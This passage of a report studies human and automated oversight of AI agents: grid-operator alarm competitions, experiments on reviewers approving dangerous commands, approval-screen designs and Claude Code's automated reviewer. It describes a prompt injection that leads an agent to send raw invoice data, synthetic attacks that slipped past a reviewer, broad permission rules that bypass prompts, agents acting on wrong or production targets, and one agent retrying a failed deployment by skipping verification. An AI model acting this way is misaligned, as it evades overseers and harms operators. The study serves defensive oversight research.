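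Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two agents of their own. One did nothing, and the other used simulation to choose corrective actions. Both agents failed in all 24 month-long scenarios, so both had the same number of blackouts to foresee. The first rule sent an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The improved rule also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if the result would be a serious overload.

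| | Valid warnings, first rule | Valid warnings, improved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that does nothing | 14 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Agent that acts | 10 of 24 | 13 of 24 |

With only 24 scenarios, the gap between 14 and 10 could be chance, but the gap between 21 and 13 is less likely to be. There are also good reasons to expect the larger gap.

If an agent does nothing, an overload during a line outage almost always ends in a blackout, so the rule is nearly always right. An agent that acts can often remove the overload, which makes the alarm needless. If the agent can fix eight out of ten such overloads, for example, the rule produces eight needless alarms and two useful ones, and the needless ones may use up the budget before a useful one is due.

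The blackouts that remain are also harder to predict. The agent has already dealt with the problems that build up slowly and visibly, so a larger share of its failures start suddenly, for example when the opponent disconnects a line on a grid that looked healthy. To foresee the other failures, the agent has to predict whether it will find a solution, which depends on its own abilities as well as the state of the grid. Xd_silly's search partly does this, but it looks only four actions, or 20 minutes, ahead and ignores uncertainty about what will happen in that time.

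The same problem probably affects agents that repair servers. If the payment company upgrades its agent, the new version will fix many of the incidents that used to trigger useful escalations. The company should test its escalation rules again, because it measured their success rate on the old agent, which failed in more obvious ways.

A separate model can also learn to predict an agent's failures. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) trained models on grid simulations that correctly predicted, in 87 percent of cases, whether the grid would survive. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common failure was. If the grid had survived in 87 percent of cases, a model that always predicted survival would have been equally accurate.

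### The 2023 competition

In 2021, an agent could lose points for failing to predict a random attack, which no agent could do. The 2023 edition was fairer because agents had to raise an alert if they might not cope with the loss of a line in the next hour, whether or not the line was actually lost. The grid was also larger, with 118 substations and 186 lines.

RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* contains a reward for training agents on this task. It applies when the opponent disconnects a line:

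| | Grid survives the next hour | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Agent had raised an alert | −1 | +2 |
| Agent had stayed silent | +1 | −10 |

These numbers imply a threshold, much like Chow's rule. If the probability of a blackout after losing the line is p, an alert earns 2p − (1 − p) on average and silence earns (1 − p) − 10p. The alert is better when:

3p − 1 > 1 − 11p, or p > 1/7

An agent trained on this reward should therefore raise an alert when it estimates more than about a 14 percent chance of a blackout. Unlike in 2021, a needless alert directly loses points, but only if the opponent attacks the line. An alert about a line that stays in service carries no penalty, although a real operator would still have to read it.

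The scoring code that RTE (2023) released gives operation 60 percent of the total, alerts 25 percent and the use of renewable energy 15 percent. The software company Artelys won because of its alert score. According to its white paper, *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), its agent scored 64.96 overall and the runner-up 64.11. The runner-up was slightly better at operating the grid and clearly better on renewables, but scored 48.97 on alerts, compared with 61.13 for Artelys. The third-placed agent scored 46.55 on alerts.

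Artelys also tested its agent on a more realistic simulator than the one it had trained on. Its score fell from 66.24 to 61.74, then rose to 63.29 after more training. Those scores leave out the alerts, so they don't show whether an agent that raises alerts at the right times in one simulator would still do so in another. That probably matters more than the change in score to a company that wants to move an agent from a simulator to a real grid.

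### An operator who is only a number

The simulated operator in these competitions never reads, misunderstands or chooses to ignore an alarm. The 2021 competition represented the operator only by α, a recovery rate that stayed the same day and night, in a crisis or a quiet week.

The budget also recovered at the same rate whether the alarms were useful or not. Marot and colleagues argue that an operator's trust should grow after a relevant warning, shrink after a needless one, and fall sharply after a failure without warning. The budget formula includes none of this. An agent that has sent five false alarms can send a sixth using the usual amount of the budget, and the simulated operator gives it full attention, though a real operator might not.

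The value of a warning also depends on what the operator can do with it. Xd_silly gave valid warnings of five blackouts. If operators could have prevented half of them, its alarms would have saved two or three weeks out of 24, but if the blackouts were already unavoidable 35 minutes ahead, the alarms would have saved none. The competition's results can't settle which is true because nobody tried to rescue the grid. The organisers chose 35 minutes themselves and said that later competitions might change it.

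Sending fewer alarms may even make them less useful. Xd_silly sent fewer than five a week, which spares the operator's attention, but Marot and colleagues acknowledge that people who rarely need to intervene lose track of what the system is doing. An operator who hasn't looked closely at the grid for two days may need most of the warning time to understand its current state, yet in the simulation this operator has a full attention budget and counts as perfectly prepared.

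### AI4REALNET

A European research project, AI4REALNET, is trying to include people in such tests. It runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of about 4 million euros, and covers power grids, railways and air traffic control. Its partners include the grid operators RTE and TenneT.

Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes the software the project is building for power grids. The software connects the simulator from the competitions to an interface where operators can see the grid, receive notifications about risks and adopt the agent's suggestions. Its alarm functions estimate uncertainty and are designed to predict the agent's failures. Bessa planned to integrate the parts at RTE in April 2026, with the last release due in March 2027.

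CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's official report for the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios. The researchers have also written protocols for measuring the workload and trust of operators using the interface, which would replace α with observations of people. The report gives no results from those protocols. It mentions work on conformal prediction but gives no figures for the method's performance on the grid.

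The project's researchers are also reconsidering what an assistant should give the operator. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, point to GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in a grid operator's control room. GridOptions offers a range of options, with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. This involves the operator in every decision, so the design depends less on an agent's ability to detect that it is about to fail.

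RTE has meanwhile begun to connect language-model agents to its simulation tools. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an agent that plans a study of the grid, such as what would happen if a certain line failed. The agent shows an engineer its plan before it starts and checks with them again before each new round of simulations. These checkpoints are fixed and don't depend on the agent's confidence. In early trials the agent completed a study with several steps, but Picault and Goubet had not yet done the measurements and user studies they planned. The agent only runs studies and doesn't control the live grid.

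### Cloud and network agents

Tests of cloud and network agents rarely reward asking for help. *NetConfArena* (2026) gives agents 480 network configuration tasks and uses hidden tests to check how the network behaves at the end. An agent that stopped halfway to ask a sensible question would presumably fail those tests. Two other network benchmarks, NIKA and NetOpsBench, score whether an agent detects and locates a fault, according to *ANI-Gamut* (2026). The cloud benchmark in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (2026) counts taking no action as an invalid recovery plan. That is reasonable for a test of repair skills, but it treats an agent that does nothing because it recognises its limits like one that restarts the wrong service.

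Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, come closer to testing whether agents stop when they should. They gave agents 69 kinds of operations task, such as rolling back a test release or silencing a known alert, and varied only the wording of the instruction. They used four levels of clarity about the intended action and four about the target, and placed the action on either a contained system or a shared one. This gives 32 versions of each task, or 2,208 prompts. A vague instruction might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit the description.

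Software then compared the system before and after each run to identify what the agent had changed. If the agent had changed nothing, Ji and colleagues recorded whether it had asked a question, refused or postponed the task.

The agents mostly guessed. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object, went further than necessary, or both in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. (The paper's abstract gives the same range as a share of all runs.) An unclear target made the agents' actions much worse. The agents were only slightly less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would spread to a shared or production system.

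This is a warning for companies that rely on an agent to be more careful when an action could cause widespread damage. The agents had read that the action would affect a production system, but most of the time this made little difference to whether they went ahead. Ji and colleagues had switched off the usual permission requests, which may have encouraged the agents to act, though a company that automates its operations might well use the same setting. This is another reason to put the gate outside the agent.

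Good average results can also hide poor judgement on particular tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested decisions such as loan approval, not infrastructure operations. GPT-5-mini's escalation behaviour implied an expected accuracy of 80 percent, close to its actual accuracy of 78 percent. But the implied figure was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 points too high on some content moderation decisions. An operations agent could similarly escalate too many restarts and too few failovers, so a benchmark should report results for each type of action.

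A benchmark could reward good escalation by giving handovers their own score. If a correct repair scores 1, a wrong repair −9 and a handover 0, an agent does best by acting only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If a handover scores the same as a wrong repair, the agent does best by always attempting a repair, even when it is guessing.

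## Controlled experiments on people who review automated actions

The grid competitions represented the operator by a number, so they couldn't measure how often a person lets a bad action through. Other researchers have had people review automation that makes mistakes and counted the mistakes they missed. Few of these experiments involve live infrastructure. Most use coding agents, cockpits or office tasks, so the results only partly apply to servers and networks.

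### One dangerous command in a coding session

Coding agents ask for permission before they run a command, much as the payment company's agent asks before a rollback. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tested how well people answer such requests before it made an automated reviewer the default in its coding agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

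The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. The automated reviewer, a model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent. The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that the reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
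|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester, the automated reviewer or both blocked 943 commands, so requiring both to approve would have stopped only about half a percentage point more than the reviewer alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the reviewer caught but only 5 percent of those it missed, which suggests that both tended to miss the same commands. If testers had judged each command independently, two would have stopped only about 25 percent, and it would have taken about 15 to match the automated reviewer.

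Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people at different points in a session. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. In any case, fatigue accounts for a small part of the failures. If every tester had performed at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143 and still approved 874.

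With this many testers, chance could shift the 13.6 percent by only about two points. The larger doubts concern the set-up:

- The testers weren't protecting their own systems. Somebody who expects to discard the environment that afternoon has little reason to read every command, whereas an on-call engineer will have to deal with the damage. The testers did know that somebody was assessing them, which probably made them more careful than they would otherwise have been.
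- The published results don't include how many safe commands the reviewer blocked by mistake. A program that blocked everything would score 100 percent on this test. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer wrongly blocks 1 percent of the safe ones. It would then stop about eleven safe commands for every dangerous one.
- Anthropic built the reviewer, paid for the test and published the result to support a change to its product. A gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for a modest bias to explain. The 89 percent is easier to doubt, because the test commands may have resembled those that the reviewer's developers had in mind.
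- The testers judged single commands during a coding session. Engineers who received a full approval packet might do better.

### Consent, veto and monitoring

Long before coding agents existed, aviation researchers studied automation that proposes an action and carries it out only if the pilot agrees, which they call management by consent. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances from air traffic control. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance combined incompatible goals or because the flight-deck automation was about to carry out a sound clearance incorrectly.

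The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the error lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance. Neither inexperience nor the rarity of errors explains the result, because the pilots were trained professionals and a problem came up in every descent.

An engineer reviewing a rollback may correctly agree that the payment service needs its previous release but overlook that the command restores a different one. Agreeing with the goal makes it easy to stop reading before the details, which is a good reason to put the exact command and the diff near the top of the review packet.

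Experiments that include a veto window are harder to find. *Teammates Instead of Tools* compared four levels of autonomy in a task where people and drones identified targets. Performance was better, and stress and workload were lower, at the two higher levels, consent and veto, than at the two lower ones. Stress was slightly higher with a veto than with consent, and one participant complained of "not having any control and just reviewing". However, an average score can rise while people catch fewer of the automation's mistakes, if those mistakes are rare.

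To separate those two effects, researchers vary the degree of automation, as in the air-traffic experiment *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. At the lower degree, the software highlighted pairs of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the participant worked out which pairs would really conflict. At the higher degree, the software also resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet, and logged this. The software failed on the same six conflicts at both degrees, so any difference in how people coped with them can't be due to the failures themselves.

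Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on this question in a 2014 meta-analysis. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload tended to fall. When the automation failed, though, people with more of it performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. The harm appeared mainly where automation chose the action as well as analysing information. On this evidence, an agent that collects the memory graphs and leaves the choice to the engineer is safer than an approval queue, where the agent has already chosen the rollback.

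One reason for the poorer performance is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied it in 1999 with a simulated flight task in which some participants had a computer that monitored the instruments and gave advice, usually correctly. These participants missed events that the computer did not flag, and followed its wrong advice even though accurate instruments contradicted it. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

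Both errors can happen in the payment incident. An engineer who approves the rollback while the graph shows steady memory use has followed wrong advice. An engineer who attests that an automatic failover went well, but doesn't check refunds because no alert covered them, has missed an event for lack of a prompt. An approval queue mostly exposes reviewers to the first error, and post-action attestation to the second.

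### Fewer prompts did not make people stricter

Sorting actions into tiers should leave reviewers with more attention for the requests that matter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested something close to this in a preregistered experiment with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

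One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model had already sorted the actions, letting eight harmless ones run and sending ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Approved every action | Model sorted first | Set own rules |
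|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model correctly passed every overreaching action to a person, but people approved 142 of the 308 requests. Even perfect sorting therefore achieves little if the reviewer approves the actions it flags. These reviewers had seen eight fewer prompts than the group that decided every action, and they were no stricter. The session was far too short to tire anyone, so the experiment doesn't rule out that sorting prevents fatigue over a working day.

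The group that set its own rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action. The rules themselves allowed little of the overreach. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent acted, and they explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. They may have relaxed because they had set the rules themselves, though Yan didn't test this explanation.

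These actions were mostly presumptuous rather than dangerous. In the group asked to approve every action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have liked the idea. An engineer has less reason to approve a failover that nobody requested. For operations, the result suggests caution about making "ask" the default. A company that sends every awkward case to the on-call engineer hasn't decided those cases, and the engineer may be more permissive at three in the morning than the company would have been in advance.

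### Do explanation artifacts help?

A prompt that shows only a command is hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had seen a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, an innocuous request to run a setup script did not show what the script contained. Explanation artifacts are meant to provide the missing information. The experiments suggest that some do, while others mainly make people more willing to agree.

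In an influential 2021 study, Bansal and colleagues asked participants to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance test, with help from a system about as accurate as they were. Adding explanations made people accept the system's answer more often, whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can persuade people without giving them a way to check the answer. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) conclude from this and later work that explanations can increase overreliance unless they make the answer easier to verify.

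They built an approval screen on that principle. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it later asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because of what happened several steps earlier. Similarly, an operations agent could edit a settings file and later request a harmless-looking restart that puts the new settings into effect.

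Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four screens, made 12 decisions apiece. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe approved | Safe approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action and its target | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

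Reviewers approved unsafe requests 31 percentage points less often with the most detailed screen than with the plainest, and safe requests only 6 points less often, so they weren't only refusing more often but also distinguishing better between the two. Most of the gain came from showing more facts. The most detailed screen added one sentence, linked to the underlying events, that stated what the action would do in combination with the earlier steps. The separate effect of this sentence is uncertain, with an estimate of 8 points fewer unsafe approvals and a range from 20 fewer to 4 more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers did equally badly with and without the sentence, approving 7 of 30 unsafe requests in each case.

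This experiment is the best evidence that a good packet helps, but half of its requests were attacks, which isn't true of a real queue. Suppose that one request in 100 is unsafe and reviewers behave as they did in the experiment. Over 1,000 requests, reviewers with the richest screen would stop about three more unsafe actions than those with the plainest, and refuse about 58 more safe ones. Reviewers would probably also look less carefully for unsafe requests if they rarely saw one.

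A better display can leave people more confident in their mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that browses the web. The usual display, a running list of the agent's steps, was so long that participants missed small errors. In one case, the participant believed a log entry that recorded three items added to a food order, although the browser showed only two.

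Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often pointed to the agent's reasonable-looking process. Among three earlier prototypes, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of that process and the most with a summary that compared the result with the requirements. Studies this small can't give reliable rates, but the pattern suggests that the rollback packet should focus on whether the proposal meets stated conditions and include less about how the agent arrived at it.

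Putting more material on the screen also divides reviewers' attention. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. Participants had to watch the agent's plan on one side of the screen and its live actions on the other, and some became more vulnerable to tricks outside the agent's path. Supervision helped mainly because participants were cautious and often ended the task when the agent did something unexpected.

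### Passing checks as false reassurance

A dry run or a passed test is also an explanation artifact, and it may be the one reviewers are most tempted to over-trust. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each and a coding agent to do the work. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions and that a pass didn't guarantee correct code.

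Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 they missed. They readily noticed defects when a check failed and a comment explained why. Their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had found a silent defect, but the time they spent was a better one. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Finding and fixing a defect also takes time, so part of that difference is a result of success rather than its cause.

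A company will therefore learn little by asking reviewers how sure they are, just as an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide unless somebody calibrates it. Review time is easy to log and may be more informative, but reviewers can easily fake it once they know they are judged on it.

The effect of a visible failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If engineers behave the same way, they will review actions in an approval queue most carefully just after a bad rollback, and the benefit may not last past the next good one.

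### Making people commit first

A reviewer who sees the agent's diagnosis first may never form an independent one. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tried to prevent this with cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept an answer. In a task about replacing ingredients in meals, some of the 199 participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the system's suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with ordinary explanations, but did not eliminate it. Participants also liked the most effective designs least. People who generally enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the designs.

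In the payment incident, the engineer could look at the graphs and the timeline first, decide whether the cause was a bad release, a surge of customers or a slow database, and only then see the agent's proposal. Disagreement between the engineer and the agent would be a useful signal. The company would also collect the independent human diagnoses it needs for learning to defer.

This step delays decisions. If it adds 30 seconds to a 90-second review and one engineer handles 25 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision rises from 4 minutes to 12, according to the queue formula. The step therefore suits only a few consequential actions.

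### Two reviewers are not always better than one

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three standards for oversight. The easiest is that a person can take over when the system reaches its limits. A harder one is that the person detects the system's errors. The hardest, which people often assume oversight must meet, is that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

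Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite, found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks rather than in creating text or images. Pairs tended to outperform the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but they tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good answers as well as bad ones.

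This is discouraging for approval queues, which are decision tasks, but the outcome also depends on how the human and automated decisions are combined. If a command runs only when both an engineer and an automated reviewer allow it, a careless engineer can't undo a correct block. Together they always stop at least as many dangerous commands as the better of the two would alone, but they also block every safe command that either one wrongly refuses. A company that lets engineers override the automated reviewer loses that guarantee, and if they approve six in seven dangerous commands, it could lose most of the protection too.

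### The dispute over routine approval

Nobody in this debate defends a stream of bare approval prompts. The disagreement is over what should replace it.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers to rebuild oversight around human attention and skill. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a system does, the less its operators practise, and the worse prepared they are for the rare case that needs them. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a danger specific to systems that learn from feedback. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of good work, tired reviewers who approve fluent summaries without proper scrutiny will train the agent to produce more such summaries.

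Besides making people commit to a judgment first, Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting reviewers judge a complete piece of work instead of each step, asking what assumption an approval rests on, and keeping the reviewer's role separate from anyone who benefits from approval. They also recommend that employers rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and have engineers regularly do the underlying work without the agent. They suggest planting errors to test reviewers, but concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

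The experiments provide some good evidence for this side. The screens that Hossain and colleagues tested cut unsafe approvals by more than half without any change in the people. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no difference, which counts against the objection that people will adapt just by using them. After participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 percent. Practice may explain some of that increase, but feedback is a plausible cause, and few approval queues give reviewers feedback.

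Beginners did worse than experts, which suggests that skill matters, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to show that reviewing an agent erodes it. Mitchell and colleagues ran no experiment for their position paper, so their full set of remedies remains untested.

The opposing view is that machines should take over routine approval. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports this argument from Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security. He compares reviewers to nurses who jump at every alarm on their first day but miss a real emergency after weeks of false ones. He says people repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

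Amazon instead sets fixed limits on destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent and narrower permissions for each task. Every agent has its own identity, and the person who deployed it remains responsible for what it does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise states that approving every action becomes impossible as agents take on longer tasks. It recommends human decisions at chosen points, with batch review and help from AI.

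Brandwine argues from experience and offers no data. The strongest evidence for his side is Anthropic's experiment, in which the automated reviewer didn't tire and caught 800 commands that people had let through. Hossain and colleagues set out to improve human approval, but they also provide evidence for his side. When they had their monitoring software block unsafe actions without asking anybody, the share of unsafe effects that went ahead fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one agent.

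Testing an automated reviewer on ordinary dangerous commands doesn't reveal all its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a safety company, built synthetic attacks to get past Anthropic's reviewer, which missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after improvements. An attacker who finds one gap can use it against every customer, whereas inattentive people fail in different ways. Software that learns its rules from past approvals would also copy the human reviewers' lapses. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

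Commercial interest is another reason for caution. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells the infrastructure on which companies run agents, and that human checkpoints slow those agents down. Yet in its own operations, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

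The two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks and limits on what an agent may do alone, and Amazon and Anthropic keep human review for consequential changes. They disagree mostly about whether poor review comes from bad design or from repetition, which no screen can fix. The experiments support the design explanation more than Brandwine allows, because reviewers failed before they had done much repetitive work. Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session, and the pilots missed conflicts after only a handful of clearances. But even with the best screen tested so far, people approved a quarter of unsafe requests when half the requests they saw were unsafe.

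An experiment could settle more of this by giving on-call engineers full review packets for systems they know, planting one bad request among hundreds of good ones, and comparing the engineers' decisions with an automated reviewer's on the same requests. It should also count how many good requests the engineers and the automated reviewer each refuse.

Until somebody runs the experiment, a company can use automated review to give people more time for each decision. If an automated reviewer took over 20 of the payment team's 25 hourly requests, the engineer could spend four minutes on each of the other five instead of 90 seconds. The engineer would then have time to diagnose the incident independently before seeing the agent's proposal, and the mean time to a decision would rise only from four minutes to six. The 20 requests would need to be ones whose errors the company can tolerate, because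 Anthropic's figures suggest that an engineer would seldom catch what the reviewer missed. The engineer would also get less practice on ordinary incidents, a loss that worries Mitchell and colleagues, so some of the saved time should go into diagnosing incidents without the agent.

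## Records from approval systems in use

Records from everyday use cover far more decisions than experiments do, made by people who have to live with the results. But usually nobody has checked which requests should have been refused, whereas researchers who plant a bad action know when a reviewer has missed it.

### How often people approve

Claude Code, the coding agent from the tester experiment, normally asks its user before it changes a file or runs a command. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 percent. The refusal rate fell by more than half, though the company doesn't say whether it counted the same way both times. Better models, new users and less careful reading could each explain the drop.

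Most commands in a coding session are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97 percent approval rate does not necessarily indicate rubber-stamping. OpenAI's automated reviewer gives a sense of what a normal rate might be. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a second agent judges requests from the company's coding agent, Codex, to act outside its sandbox, a restricted area where it can work freely. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer examined each of the other 720 and refused seven, so it approved 99 percent, more than Claude Code's users did. The comparison is loose because the two products send different requests for review. The experiment in which testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands is much better evidence of careless approval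 than any overall approval rate.

Many users avoid at least some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules are narrow, such as one that permits a code formatter. Others permit every command that starts with `python`, which allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic reports that 5 percent had a rule permitting any command and another 43 percent had broad rules like the `python` one. It is unclear whether those are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules, so either about half or about a quarter of users had removed most of the protection. The prompts were switched off at the start of 25 percent of interactive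 sessions.

Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff allowed every command beginning with `python`, and that one settings file permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without safeguards.

The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still see. A company that runs an approval queue should also count the actions that reach production without passing through it, since a strict queue does little good if engineers have written rules to bypass it.

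Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Anthropic interprets both changes as experienced users shifting from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

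That is plausible, but an interruption doesn't always mean someone caught a mistake. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to supply missing context or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from the start. In operations, stepping in works only if there is time. An engineer can stop a rollback that restarts four payment instances at a time, but a database failover may finish before anyone has started reading the log.

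### Whole plans and single commands

Claude Code can also present a plan before starting work. Users rejected 39 percent of those plans, compared with 3 percent of single permission requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a proposal they can understand as a whole. An engineer can see that a plan to fix the payment service leaves out refunds, but would struggle to notice this while approving 16 commands one by one.

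Some of the gap would exist even if people read both with equal care, because a plan contains more to object to. Suppose that a plan has 16 steps, that a user would object to 3 percent of steps, and that one objection is enough to reject the plan. The chance of rejection is then:

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

The number chosen happens to reproduce the published figure, but the result shows that a large gap can occur without any difference in attention.

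There are other explanations too. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different approach or want to add a requirement. Rejecting a plan wastes little effort because no work has begun. People who ask for plans may already be more careful, and once they have approved one, they mostly expect the commands that follow. The published figures don't show how many rejected plans were harmful, or how many harmful plans people accepted.

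The data are still a reason to try plans as the main unit of review in operations. But approving a plan doesn't settle the details of each command, and the pilots in the consent experiment did worst on such details, so software should check them. The engineer would approve the plan, and the gate would refuse any command whose target or parameters differ from those in the plan.

### How the automated reviewer decides

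Anthropic describes how Claude Code's automated reviewer, which the company calls auto mode, handles each action:

1. Fixed rules let safe actions through. These include reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and edits inside the project's folder, which version control can reverse. The user's narrow rules still apply, but auto mode suspends broad ones such as the rule for `python`.
2. A fast filter judges everything else. A model answers with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
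3. A slower check looks again at whatever the filter flagged. It uses the same material but reasons step by step before deciding.
4. If the slower check also objects, the action doesn't run. The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running unattended with nobody to ask, the process ends.

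The model applies more than 20 default rules about what to block, including mass deletion, switching off logs and deploying to production. It makes exceptions for actions the user has clearly authorised. In one incident from the company's log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried with an option that skips verification. The reviewer is designed to block that retry.

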